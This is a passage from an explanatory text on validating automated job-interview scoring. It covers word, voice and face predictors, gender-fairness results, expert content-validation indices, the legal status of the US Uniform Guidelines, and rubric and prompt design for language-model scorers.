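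Dictionaries group words into categories that people can understand, such as anxiety or assent, and count how often each occurs. They suit theory-driven selection because a developer can choose a category by name. They also ignore context, so "I noticed nothing" adds to a count of noticing words. Scores based on dictionary categories may be more repeatable than scores that also use phrases. In Hickman and colleagues' repeated interviews, an earlier version of the interviewer-trained models used dictionary categories without phrase counts. Its test-retest correlation was about .58, compared with .50 for the final models. Hickman and colleagues suggest that phrases vary more than categories because an open question can draw out a different story each time.

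Counts of words and phrases pick up content that no dictionary has a category for. In all three of Hickman and colleagues' samples, phrases containing "help" raised the score for agreeableness, which is easy to justify. Phrases containing "one" raised the score for openness, which is harder to justify. The phrases applicants use also depend on the question and on their line of work. If several good answers about change happen to concern new software, a model may learn to reward the word "software".

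Embeddings can represent "I saw it coming" and "I picked up the early signs" as similar in meaning, although the phrases share few words. They usually converge better with ratings than word counts do. But a single number in an embedding has no meaning that a theory could connect to noticing or adjusting, so a developer has to accept or reject the embedding as a whole.

Voice predictors can add information about traits that people show in how they speak. Loudness and speech rate raised extraversion scores in all of Hickman and colleagues' samples. But voice predictors also reflect accent, gender and microphone quality, and there is little reason to expect them to help score an interview about past adaptability.

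Face and gesture software measures movements such as raised lip corners or a turned head. Variation in smiling also consistently predicted extraversion. Stretched and parted lips together slightly lowered the emotional stability score in all three samples, and Hickman and colleagues connect this combination with fear or tension while speaking. Such a cue might show how applicants feel in the interview, but it can't show whether they rewrote a delivery schedule last spring.

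Models can reach similar convergence with very different mixtures of words, voice and face. Hickman and colleagues added up the weights that each model gave to these inputs. On average, words received 80% to 87% of the weight for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, 54% for conscientiousness, and only 34% for extraversion, less than voice. The share for extraversion varied from 17.5% in one sample to 60% in another, but the extraversion models converged well with the ratings in every sample, so convergence was no reason to prefer one mixture.

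### Words, voice and face compared

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, tested what each type of input contributes to hireability scores. They recorded mock interviews with 733 people, mostly students, and trained raters judged whether they would recommend hiring each person. They then selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly equal average ratings. They trained separate random forests on about 5,650 predictors from words, 125 from voice, 250 from face and body, and all three sets combined, and repeated this 100 times with different splits of the data.

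The table shows four average results for each input. Accuracy is the rank correlation between machine scores and human ratings. Gender detectability is how well a separate model could tell men from women using the same predictors, where .50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect. The accuracy gap is the correlation for women minus the correlation for men. The adverse-impact ratio is the lower hiring rate divided by the higher one, assuming that an employer hires the top 10%. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a ratio below .80 can count as evidence of discrimination.

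| Input | Accuracy | Gender detectability | Accuracy gap | Adverse-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | .45 | .73 | .04 | .87 |
| Voice | .35 | .99 | .07 | .87 |
| Face and body | .16 | .79 | .15 | .52 |
| All inputs | .46 | .98 | .09 | .76 |
| All inputs, after removing gendered predictors | .38 | .51 | .00 | .87 |

The clearest result in the study is that adding voice and face to words raised accuracy by only .01 and made gender almost perfectly detectable. The figures on group differences are less precise than they look, because all 100 repetitions used the same 524 people. With 262 people of each sex, the standard error of the difference between the men's and women's accuracy correlations is about .08, so most of the accuracy gaps could be due to chance. The hiring ratios are based on 52 hires. Hiring 52 people at random would give an average ratio of about .82, so .76 is unremarkable,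 but the .52 for face and body is harder to attribute to chance.

The last row comes from a procedure that repeatedly removed the ten predictors most useful for detecting gender until the rest predicted gender only at chance level. It left about 3,760 word predictors, eight voice predictors and almost none for face and body. Accuracy fell from .46 to .38. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from contamination that the raters shared, and some from relevant information. Booth and colleagues illustrate the problem with a warehouse job that requires heavy lifting. Strength is related to an applicant's sex but necessary for the job, so a rule that removes every gendered predictor would remove it. A developer needs a theory of the job as well as a test for gender to decide which predictors to keep.

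Booth and colleagues also discuss an earlier study of hospitality interviews, in which the model was more accurate for men than for women. The researchers in that study suspected that the gap came from predictors of "powerful speech", a way of speaking that tends to be credited in men and penalized in women.

Newer studies agree that words carry most of the information, but differ on how much the other inputs add. Zhang and colleagues compared many models on the personality ratings of 130 people held out of training. The best text model had an average squared error of .125 and the best combined model .123, a negligible difference. The best video-only and audio-only models had errors of .161 and .190. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, trained models to predict cognitive ability, found that voice and nonverbal behaviour added nothing to words, and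 concluded that such models should use only words. Their result is informative because two of their three targets were general mental ability and verbal ability, which do not depend on whether a rater liked the applicant's voice.

Wang and colleagues found a larger benefit. Their system's rank correlation with human ratings was .54 with all inputs, .44 without words, .46 without voice and .49 without video. The test covered only about 30 people, a tenth of the dataset, and they did not report results by gender or ethnicity either. The raters could see and hear the people they rated, so part of the gain may come from reproducing what the raters thought of a voice or a face.

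### Designed features and discovered features

Developers of automated essay scoring faced the same choice before interview scoring became common. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional method at testing organisations, where specialists in language technology designed features to match the scoring rubric and cover the construct, then combined them with a simple method such as linear regression. The paper ranks designed features as the most transparent option, followed by general linguistic features, embeddings, and a language model that produces a score from a prompt. It lists a documented link between each feature and the rubric as part of the evidence for the scores only for designed features.

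The precedent applies only partly to interviews. An essay is the performance that the marker judges, so a grammatical error can be a direct sample of the writer's skill, but an interview answer about adapting to change describes a performance that happened elsewhere. A feature that is part of the construct in a writing test, such as sentence variety, may therefore be contamination in an interview.

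One advantage of choosing predictors from theory is that people can inspect them. An employer can explain to a rejected applicant or a court why the score depends on describing a revised plan, but would struggle to explain a positive weight on the word "one". A short list of predictors also gives the model fewer chances to fit accidental correlations. Hickman and colleagues call automated interviews a form of empirical keying, an old test construction practice in which developers keep whatever items predict the target. This maximises convergence without checking whether the scores also measure something else.

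The argument against choosing predictors from theory is that the theory may be incomplete. Experts on adaptability can list only the signs they have thought of, and applicants may reveal the competency in other ways. Booth and colleagues, who warn against adding every available predictor, accept that more predictors can reduce deficiency. In the earlier example, suppose the developer's theory overlooked a fourth cue, whether applicants checked that the new plan was working, which correlates .50 with the ratings. If this cue also correlates .60 with adaptability, a data-driven model that uses all four cues will correlate .72 with adaptability. That is slightly better than either score based on the two theory-chosen cues (.67 and .71), even though the model still rewards length. If the cue correlates only .30 with adaptability, the model's correlation falls to .54, well below both theory-based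 scores.

The dispute is therefore about whether the theory misses more than the raters add. Convergence can't settle this, because the data-driven model has the same convergence, .84, in both versions of the example. Measures that don't depend on the raters, such as later job performance, are more useful.

Many developers could use both theory and data, with theory limiting the candidate predictors and data setting their weights. Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, tried this at Aspiring Minds, an assessment company, with data from 810 jobseekers in India, the United States, Britain and other European countries. At least five raters scored each video for how much positive emotion, confidence and engagement the applicant expressed. For each quality, five specialists in organisational psychology marked every facial movement as a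 positive sign, a negative sign or irrelevant. The model could use only the movements they had approved, and it learned the weights from the ratings.

The researchers compared this design with a deep-learning model that was free to use any pattern in the facial images. The table shows each model's correlation with the ratings:

| Quality | Expert-chosen facial predictors | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
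| Positive emotion | .57 | .65 |
| Confidence | .68 | .66 |
| Engagement | .68 | .66 |

Singhania and colleagues argue that when an expert-guided model and a deep-learning model are equally accurate, fairness favours the simpler one. They chose the expert-guided model for confidence and engagement, and deep learning for positive emotion. Expert choice of predictors had not made the positive emotion score specific to its construct, because the score correlated as highly with ratings of engagement (.58) as with ratings of positive emotion. The deep-learning score separated the two better, correlating .56 with engagement and .65 with positive emotion.

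The experts chose among facial movements but not among the nearly 2,000 voice measurements, because people can't interpret those. Both models received the voice data in compressed form. Singhania and colleagues found that the confidence score depended mostly on tone of voice, so no expert had examined the inputs that mattered most for that score.

Wang and colleagues' newer system has a similar gap. Simple rules link observations to ratings, for example speaking pace to speaking skill, and training encourages the model to follow them. The rules improved its rank correlation slightly, from .52 to .54. But the model also receives embeddings of the recording, which the rules do not constrain. Removing the readable observations lowered the correlation to .44, and removing the embeddings lowered it to .26. An employer who reads the list of observations therefore sees only part of what produced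 the score, and probably the smaller part.

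## Checking predictors with expert judges

The table of candidate predictors for adaptability records one developer's view of what each might reflect. In content validation, a panel of judges checks that view by comparing the predictors with the definition of the construct. The judges decide whether each predictor belongs to the construct, since one that doesn't will probably contaminate the score. They also decide whether the predictors together cover every facet, since the score will be deficient if they don't. Because judges assess relevance one predictor at a time, they can find every predictor relevant even when the set misses a facet.

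Psychologists often skip this check even for questionnaires. In *Content Validation Guidelines*, Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019) found that 33 of the 56 articles that introduced new scales in four leading journals between 2010 and 2016 reported no content validation, while only one left out reliability. Similarly, Low, Mair and colleagues write in *Text Psychometrics* that researchers who score text by machine mostly report convergence, meaning how well a model predicts the codes that people gave the same texts.

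### Setting up the panel

The best-known methods use different kinds of judges. Lawshe (1975), whose method was designed for hiring tests, used people who knew the job. Anderson and Gerbing (1991) and Hinkin and Tracey (1999) wrote about questionnaires and preferred judges without training in psychology. Anderson and Gerbing wanted the judges to resemble the people who would later fill in the questionnaire. That reason is weaker for interviews, because applicants never read the predictors. A judge of interview predictors needs to know how people in the job behave and how they talk about it, so a panel for warehouse supervisor interviews might consist of five experienced managers and five psychologists.

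The panel should not include the developers who chose the predictors or the raters who scored the training interviews. A rater who rewards long answers may also think that word count belongs in the score.

Judges need a definition of adaptability, including what it excludes, and definitions of a few neighbouring constructs. They also need a plain description of each predictor, with some answers that score high on it and some that score low. Without these answers, they could assess only the description, which may not match the number the model receives.

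Ideally, the judges should not know how strongly each predictor correlates with the human ratings, because people are good at inventing reasons for a result they already know. They should also record their answers separately before any discussion, as raters should, so that they don't influence one another.

### Lawshe's ratio

Lawshe's judges decide whether each item on a test is "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not necessary" for doing the job well. A developer can ask the same about each predictor and the competency. If *n* of *N* judges answer "essential", the content validity ratio is

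(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if every judge answers "essential", 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none does. With ten judges, *N*/2 is 5, so nine "essential" votes give (9 − 5)/5, or .80, and six give (6 − 5)/5, or .20.

Six "essential" votes from a panel of ten are weak evidence that experts support a predictor. If experts in general are evenly split, a panel of ten will still produce six or more "essential" votes 38% of the time, eight or more 5.5% of the time, and nine or more 1.1% of the time. To pass such a predictor less than 5% of the time, a developer has to require nine votes from a panel of ten, or all five from a panel of five.

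The ratio has two weaknesses for this purpose. It treats "useful but not essential" and "not necessary" alike, so six "essential" votes out of ten give .20 whether the other four judges considered the predictor useful or unnecessary. "Essential" is also a demanding standard for a predictor. An applicant can show adaptability in several ways, so a careful judge might call every sign of it useful and none essential. The question works better for skills the job requires than for interchangeable signs of a skill.

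### Comparing the construct with its neighbours

A judge may agree that a predictor fits adaptability without noticing that it fits something else better. Anderson and Gerbing's method guards against this. The judges receive definitions of several constructs and assign each item to the one it fits best. For *N* judges, let *n*c be the number who choose the intended construct and *n*o the number who choose its most popular rival. The method yields two indices:

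- the proportion of substantive agreement, *n*c/*N*;
- the substantive-validity coefficient, (*n*c − *n*o)/*N*.

Suppose that 20 judges sort two of the candidate predictors, with planning, initiative and oral communication as the neighbours:

| Predictor | Adaptability | Planning | Initiative | Oral communication | Agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the old plan with the new one | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 | .75 | .60 |
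| Word count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 | .10 | −.70 |

For the first predictor, agreement is 15/20, or .75, and the coefficient is (15 − 3)/20, or .60. If all five dissenters had chosen planning, agreement would still be .75, but the coefficient would fall to .50. The coefficient therefore better shows whether the panel links the predictor to one particular rival construct. Most of these judges assign word count to oral communication, so the developer also learns that including it would bring oral communication into the score.

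In Hinkin and Tracey's method, the judges rate how well each item fits every definition. In their demonstration, 57 business students rated 39 statements about leadership against four definitions, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Colquitt and colleagues turned these ratings into two indices. The correspondence index is the average rating on the intended construct divided by the number of points on the scale. The distinctiveness index is the average difference between the rating on the intended construct and the ratings on neighbouring constructs, divided by the number of points minus one.

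In one example on a seven-point scale, a set of items averages 5.80 for its own construct and 3.60 and 4.20 for two neighbouring constructs. Correspondence is 5.80/7, or .83. The differences are 2.20 and 1.60, which average 1.90, so distinctiveness is 1.90/6, or .32. The correspondence index slightly overstates how well poor items match their construct. Because the lowest rating is 1, a set that every judge rates "not at all" still scores .14 on a seven-point scale and .20 on a five-point scale.

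### What counts as a good result

One of the articles in Colquitt and colleagues' review kept an item only if both sorting indices reached .75, a threshold dating to Hinkin's 1985 doctoral dissertation. The plan comparison in the table above would meet that threshold on agreement but not on the coefficient. Other articles used different thresholds, often without a clear reason.

To provide a common standard, Colquitt and colleagues tested all 112 scales from the 56 articles with both methods, using 6,240 employed Americans as judges. A developer can then compare a new result with those of published scales instead of picking a round number as a cutoff. The six published studies that reported correspondence on Hinkin and Tracey's method had averages between .74 and .98. Distinctiveness in three studies ranged from .06 to .97, probably because some constructs were much more similar than others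 to the constructs they were compared with. The four scales in Hinkin and Tracey's demonstration, which came from an existing questionnaire and measure parts of the same style of leadership, had distinctiveness values of only .11 to .24.

The choice of neighbouring constructs therefore matters as much as the threshold. Almost any sign of adaptability would look distinctive next to physical strength and numeracy. Colquitt and colleagues recommend well-established constructs that are neither typical causes nor typical effects of the one being measured. For an interview score, it also makes sense to include the most likely contaminant, so the table includes oral communication.

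Colquitt and colleagues based their benchmarks on statements that people rate about themselves or their work, and they call this a key boundary condition. Nobody has shown that a count of phrases should reach the same values. The benchmarks also only show how a result compares with those of 112 scales. Many of these scales came from articles that reported no content validation, so an average result among them is not necessarily a good one.

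### A grid of facets and predictors

Colquitt and colleagues point out that neither the sorting method nor the rating method tests for deficiency. In both, judges assess only the items on the list. Lawshe's ratio has the same limitation. To find what is missing, the judges need a grid with the predictors in the rows and the parts of the construct in the columns.

The top anchors of the adaptability rating scale supply the columns: early signs and effects for noticing, a new plan and its later revision for adjusting. Suppose that ten judges vote on six predictors with Lawshe's question, then mark every part of adaptability that each predictor reflects:

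| Predictor | Lawshe's ratio | Early signs | Effects | New plan | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a sign of the change before it took effect | .80 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Names effects of the change on other tasks or people | .80 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Compares the old plan with the new one | .60 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Words of cause and condition | −.60 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Word count | −1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
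| Speech rate and pauses | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer requires nine "essential" votes, only the first two predictors remain. Both are about noticing, so the strict relevance test produces a score that ignores half of the competency. The plan comparison missed the threshold by one vote.

Lowering the requirement to eight votes increases coverage from two of the four parts of adaptability to three. If the parts are independent and equally important, and each predictor captures its part perfectly, the score's correlation with adaptability rises from 2/√(2 × 4), or .71, to 3/√(3 × 4), or .87. The average ratio of the chosen predictors falls from .80 to .73, however, so a developer who reported only that average would prefer the set that covers less of adaptability.

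The plan comparison now passes on relevance, but the set still fails on coverage because the last column is empty. An applicant who rewrote the delivery schedule, saw that the drivers could not keep to it and rewrote it again would score no higher than one who stopped after the first rewrite. The set needs a new predictor, such as whether the answer describes a later change to the plan. The interview may also need a new question, since few applicants will mention a second revision unless asked how the first one worked out.

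If the job analysis overlooked a part of adaptability, the grid will have no column for it and won't show the gap. It helps to ask each judge, before showing them the list, what they would expect an adaptable supervisor to say. Answers that fit none of the columns are a reason to return to the definition.

The grid also needs to be checked again after the model has learned its weights. Suppose the two surviving predictors for noticing receive weights of .45 and .40, and the one for planning receives .15 because the raters cared little about planning. All three predictors are still in the model, but noticing accounts for 85% of the total weight. The applicants' scores therefore mostly reflect noticing, even though the judges approved a list that covered both facets.

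### Predictors that nobody can read

Judges can discuss a phrase or a pause, but not the 212th number in an embedding. Dictionaries are easier to check. A language model can draft the word list, and Low and colleagues recommend having experts vet it. They add that a dictionary reliably includes obvious words, such as "anorexia" for concerns about eating, which an otherwise accurate deep-learning model may miss.

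A developer who wants to keep an embedding has to give the judges something else to review, such as a list of influential phrases. To make the list, the developer deletes a phrase from an answer, scores the answer again and records the change, then repeats this for many phrases and answers. The judges see the phrases that changed the score most, each in its sentence, and treat them as predictors. If deleting "before the first lorry went out" lowers the score, the model may be responding to early action. If deleting "software" lowers the score whatever the answer says happened to the software, the model has probably learned which industry the good answers came from.

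This method can make an important idea look unimportant, because when an applicant makes the same point twice, deleting either mention may barely change the score. The shortened answers are also unlike anything in the training data. A judge who sees only the 50 most influential phrases cannot tell how much of the score depends on the rest of the answer or on its length.

The judges can also compare whole answers. The developer picks pairs in which one answer scored much higher than the other, hides the scores and asks which applicant showed more adaptability. A judge choosing at random would agree with the machine on 16 or more of 20 pairs less than 1% of the time. However, this agreement is again convergent evidence, now from new raters. If the machine scores long answers higher and the judges also favor them, the two will agree because of length, not adaptability. Using pairs of equal length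 rules out that explanation, and asking the judges to write down what separates the two answers is more informative than counting their choices.

The third substitute changes the scoring system itself. A model extracts features that people can read, such as whether the applicant described a sign of the change before it took effect, and a simple formula then combines them into a score. The judges can check every feature with the ratio, the sorting task and the grid, much as they could check the rubric in the prompt of a language model that scores answers directly.

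Having judges review readable features works only if the scoring formula uses no other inputs. Wang and colleagues' system also used embeddings, and leaving them out lowered convergence, as it may in other systems. Even so, readable features are the only one of the three substitutes that lets judges inspect everything that enters the score. Influential words and paired answers only sample a finished model's behavior, so they are better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out.

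### Whether agreement shows measurement

The American personnel psychologist Robert Guion objected in the 1970s that expert agreement concerns a test's content, whereas validity concerns what people infer from its scores. The judges never see the scores, so all ten may approve of a predictor that records early signs even if it measures nothing useful. If interview coaches teach every applicant to begin with an early sign, the predictor takes the same value for everyone. The predictor can also partly measure accent, if speech recognition garbles the relevant sentence for people with some accents.

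Experts can also agree because they share a mistaken theory, and no index of agreement can detect this. In Singhania and colleagues' study, for example, specialists approved the facial movements used to score positive emotion, but the score was still not specific to positive emotion.

Defenders of expert review can accept most of this objection. Messick treats content as one kind of evidence for interpreting a score, so they need not treat it as proof. Content evidence can still catch faults that other evidence misses. In the earlier two-facet example, convergence could not distinguish the perfect score from the one made of noticing plus length. A judge who saw both lists of predictors could quickly tell them apart, because one includes a word count and nothing about planning.

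Expert judgments also lead to predictions that can be tested against data. Anderson and Gerbing had two groups of 20 students sort 35 statements into five personality constructs. Colquitt and colleagues report that the sorting indices predicted how strongly each statement was related to its intended construct in a later statistical analysis of people's answers. This supports the method for statements whose meaning any reader can see. It is weaker evidence for predictors such as pitch or cause words, whose link to the construct is a matter of theory.

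Guion's objection is therefore decisive when an employer's only evidence for a score is expert agreement, but much weaker when the employer uses the judges to choose predictors and then tests the scores.

### Content evidence in American law

Employers in the United States have had a legal reason to collect content evidence since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines cover tests, interviews and other ways of choosing staff. If a procedure has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate, the employer is supposed to show that it is valid. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence: content evidence, correlations with job performance, and evidence about constructs.

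The Guidelines define content more narrowly than psychologists do. The employer must show that the procedure is a representative sample of the job's content (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2016). A procedure that measures a skill or ability can also qualify if the employer defines it through observable work behaviour, shows that important parts of the job require it, and tests it in a way that closely resembles the work. The employer needs a job analysis in every case. To rank applicants on content evidence alone, the employer must also show that higher scorers are likely to do the job better.

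Content evidence cannot be the main support for a procedure intended to measure "intelligence, aptitude, personality, commonsense, judgment, leadership, and spatial ability". It is also unsuitable for a procedure that tests what employees will learn on the job.

Adaptability is hard to classify under these rules. If the employer describes it as a trait, content evidence is not acceptable. If the employer defines it as reworking a delivery schedule when supplies change, and supervisors must do that regularly, it looks more like an ability. But an applicant in an interview only talks about a past schedule and does not rework one. Amazon's simulation, in which people replied to events in a working day, comes closer to a sample of work than a recorded interview does. The expert check in this section does not resolve the classification, because the judges compare predictors with a construct, not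 the whole procedure with the job as the Guidelines require.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines' validation rules are unlawful, although it described the Guidelines as still in effect. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. The office objected to the burden on employers, counting 19 "essential" items of documentation for a content study, 25 for a construct study and 34 for a study of job performance. Under its reading of the law, hiring requirements are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

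The Office of Personnel Management has since removed references to the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring, but kept the requirements that selection practices be job-related and rest on a sound job analysis. The EEOC plans to go further. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission's July agenda projected a final rescission of the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, and a separate proposal to end the record-keeping rules, though agencies often miss the dates on such agendas. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review.

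Title VII would still apply if the EEOC rescinded the Guidelines. As the National Law Review explains, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still challenge a procedure that has an adverse impact, and the employer would still have to prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The official method of proving this would disappear, but courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles, and they can disagree with the Justice Department about how much proof the statute requires. The National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records. For a content study, those would include the job analysis, the definitions, each judge's votes and the grid.

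## Scoring with a prompted language model

When a developer prompts a language model to score interviews, the rubric in the prompt is the only written statement of what the score should measure. Judges have no list of predictors to review. If a trained model uses word count, anyone can look up the weight it received. A prompted model takes in the whole transcript, including its length, the applicant's dialect and the name of a former employer, and developers can only infer from the scores which of these affect them.

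Prompting also changes where contamination comes from. A model trained on human ratings reproduces the raters' habits. A model prompted with only a rubric has no access to those ratings, so it can't reproduce a local panel's preference for long answers. It still has associations from its own training text, though, and these may include a link between long answers and good ones.

Organisational psychologists were testing the method by 2024. The conference symposium *Applications of NLP to Human Resource Management* (Campion, Campion and colleagues, 2024) included a paper by Stockdale, Liu, Ansari and Hickman on initial validity evidence for scoring interviews this way. Studies from 2026 examine the individual design choices more closely.

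### A vague prompt and a facet-by-facet prompt

A short prompt for adaptability might read:

> You are an experienced interviewer. Read the answer below and rate the applicant's adaptability from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

A developer who starts from the rating scale for warehouse supervisors would write a separate prompt for each facet. The one for noticing could read:

> The applicant answered this question: "Describe a time when you had to adapt to a substantial change at work. How did you first realise that things were changing?" Rate only how the applicant noticed the change. Give a 1 if they learned of it only after it had caused a problem, a 3 if they understood it after the announcement and saw its main effect on their own work, and a 5 if they picked up early signs and worked out effects that others had missed. Before rating, copy out the sentences that show what the applicant noticed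 and when. If there are none, reply "no evidence" instead of giving a number. Give no credit for length, fluency or the new plan.

A second prompt would do the same for adjusting, and a line of ordinary code would average the two ratings.

| Question | Vague prompt | Facet-by-facet prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What does adaptability cover? | Whatever the model associates with the word | Noticing and adjusting |
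| How much does each facet count? | Unknown, and perhaps different for each answer | Half each |
| What separates a 3 from a 5? | Nothing in writing | The anchors |
| What if the answer contains no evidence? | Probably a low or middling rating | A separate code |
| Do length and fluency count? | Nothing rules them out | The developer has ruled them out, but the model may not comply |
| What counts as an early sign? | Open | Still open |

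With the vague prompt, the applicant who spotted that the old stock codes would no longer match might get a 4 because she noticed the problem early, because she rewrote the delivery schedule, or because her answer reads well. A reader couldn't tell from the score which reason applied. The facet prompts at least separate the first two.

Prompt instructions do more to reduce construct deficiency than contamination. If one of the two model calls deals only with noticing, the score can hardly leave noticing out. But telling a model to disregard length does not remove length from the transcript, whereas deleting word count from a regression removes at least that one input.

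### Rubric detail

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) examines the scoring of an interview format that universities use to admit students to healthcare courses. Applicants respond to a series of short scenarios, such as consoling a grieving friend. The dataset contained 1,001 answers to four scenarios. Experts watched videos of the answers and rated them from 1 to 7 on nine criteria, while the models received only transcripts.

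The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The interviews came with one broad rubric for all four scenarios, so the researchers used school essays from a public dataset to test the effect of rubric detail. In one version they replaced the detailed rubric with a generic one, in which the top grade meant "a clear and consistent command of this trait". In another they kept the detailed rubric but removed the three scored example essays.

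| Comparison with human ratings | Essays on patience | Essays on laughter |
|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | .62 | .53 |
| Model with detailed rubric and examples | .64 | .66 |
| Model with generic rubric and examples | .56 | .54 |
| Model with detailed rubric, no examples | .51 | .50 |

More detailed rubrics improved agreement by .08 and .12, but the model still reached more than 80% of its best agreement with a rubric that contained almost no detail. The name of the trait, three scored examples and the model's general associations with good essays were enough to reach that level.

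Huynh and colleagues write that their interview scoring is as reliable as scoring by human experts. They report agreement between human raters only for the essays, so the interview results do not support that comparison.

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, studied teachers and other aspiring school principals in Tennessee. Participants wrote about a choice between two candidates for a teaching job, and some also answered an interview question about how they would hire good teachers. Six models scored the answers using the rubric alone, the rubric with examples, or the rubric with examples and a step-by-step reason for each example's score. The table shows intraclass correlations for 141 written answers, with ranges from the worst model to the best.

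| What the raters scored | Human raters with one another | Rubric only | With examples | With examples and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which candidate the person preferred | .86 | .73–.95 | .85–.95 | .89–.96 |
| Which hiring priorities the person mentioned | .56 | .39–.62 | .51–.71 | .54–.69 |
| How convincing the reasoning was | .79 | .40–.63 | .50–.69 | .60–.74 |

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the human figures describe single raters, while each model figure compares the average of ten runs with the average human rating, and averaging reduces noise. Even so, no model matched the humans on reasoning, the item with the least concrete rubric. For the interview question, Rubin and Grissom divided reasoning into four narrower items, such as the use of evidence and collaborative decision making, and report the same patterns. Dividing a competency into facets may therefore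 not be enough if the anchors for each facet remain abstract.

### Example answers

Examples show a model how the raters use the scale. Without examples, the largest Llama model that Huynh and colleagues used for development reached a kappa of only .22 on the question about the grieving friend. With one low, one medium and one high example, it reached .36, the best of the 24 arrangements they tried. Adding a fourth example gave worse results because the model's scores drifted towards the last example's score.

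Some of this gain may come from correcting leniency, since the models tended to rate too high. Suppose a model always rates applicants one point higher than the raters do, and both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 1.00, but kappa is .67. Examples that corrected the leniency would raise kappa to 1.00 without improving the ranking.

Rubin and Grissom found that examples helped weak models most. On reasoning, examples with reasons raised Amazon's Nova Lite from .40 to .60 but GPT-5 only from .60 to .63.

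Examples in the prompt also bring back the raters' habits. Suppose, as before, that the ratings equal C1 + C2 + L, where C1 is noticing, C2 is adjusting and L is the length of the answer. An answer at the 95th percentile of these ratings is, on average, .95 of a standard deviation longer than the mean, and one at the 5th percentile is shorter by the same amount. The high and low examples therefore differ as much in length as in noticing, on average, and the model can't learn from them which difference to follow. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing examples of similar length, or by including a short answer that deserves a 5. A developer using only three examples can also check that the best one isn't the only one about new software.

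### One competency per call or several

When a model returns nine scores in one reply, each score depends on the text before it, including the earlier scores, so a high first score can raise the rest. Huynh and colleagues used one call to clean the transcript, then scored each criterion in a separate call with examples chosen for that criterion. Kappa on the grieving-friend question rose from .36 to .53.

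The team made the three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Their experiments with a small trained model are a partial guide. Scoring the criteria separately lowered the model's average kappa from .25 to .17 on raw transcripts, but cleaning the transcripts as well raised it to .32.

The cleaning prompt removed filler words, introductions and repeated points. That should reduce contamination from long-windedness. It could also cause deficiency if the model mistakes an applicant's second revision of a delivery schedule for a repetition of the first and cuts it. A developer can check for this by comparing a sample of the cleaned transcripts with the originals.

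Scoring each construct in a separate call can't remove the effect of a general impression, because every call still receives the same fluent or halting answer. Prompted models often produce scores that don't separate constructs well. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a study of chatbot interviews, found that scores from a prompt without examples agreed moderately with raters but did not distinguish the personality traits well. Human raters also have this difficulty, as Amazon's raters did with the seven skills in its simulation.

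### Which model

In the final comparison by Huynh and colleagues, four models used the same rubric, examples and cleaned transcripts on all four scenarios:

| Model | Kappa | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | .62 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .62 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | .47 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | .43 | 1.25 |

The researchers developed the prompts on an earlier Llama model, which may have favoured Llama 4. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking matters less than the size of the gap.

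The two leading models also differ in ways that their kappas don't reflect. Giving every applicant the average human rating would have produced an error of about 1.10, judging by the spread of those ratings. Gemini's error was larger, even though it agreed with the raters about who was stronger, so its scores must have been more spread out than theirs, or higher or lower on average. An employer with a fixed pass mark would therefore pass different people depending on the model, even if both models ranked applicants in much the same order.

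Whether to prompt a model or train one is also unsettled. The best trained model in the mini-interview study reached only .32, but it was far smaller than the prompted models, so the gap may reflect size as well as method. Couvillion (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, also found that prompted models scored workplace competencies better than trained ones. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found the reverse in a large sample. In that study, which predicted self-reported personality, prompts without examples did worst and fine-tuned language models did best. Training is probably better when a large set of target scores is available, and prompting when a new interview question has only a handful of rated answers.

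Another option is to average the scores of several models. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring*, seven commercial models scored personality from spontaneous speech and video diaries. The average across models agreed better with self-reports than the scores of individual models did. As with human raters, averaging reduces the effect of tendencies specific to one model, but not of those that all the models share.

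### The rating scale

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March 2026. The prompt told each model to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and rate an answer for a software engineering job on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The prompt had no rubric, anchors or named competency, so it was close to the vague prompt above.

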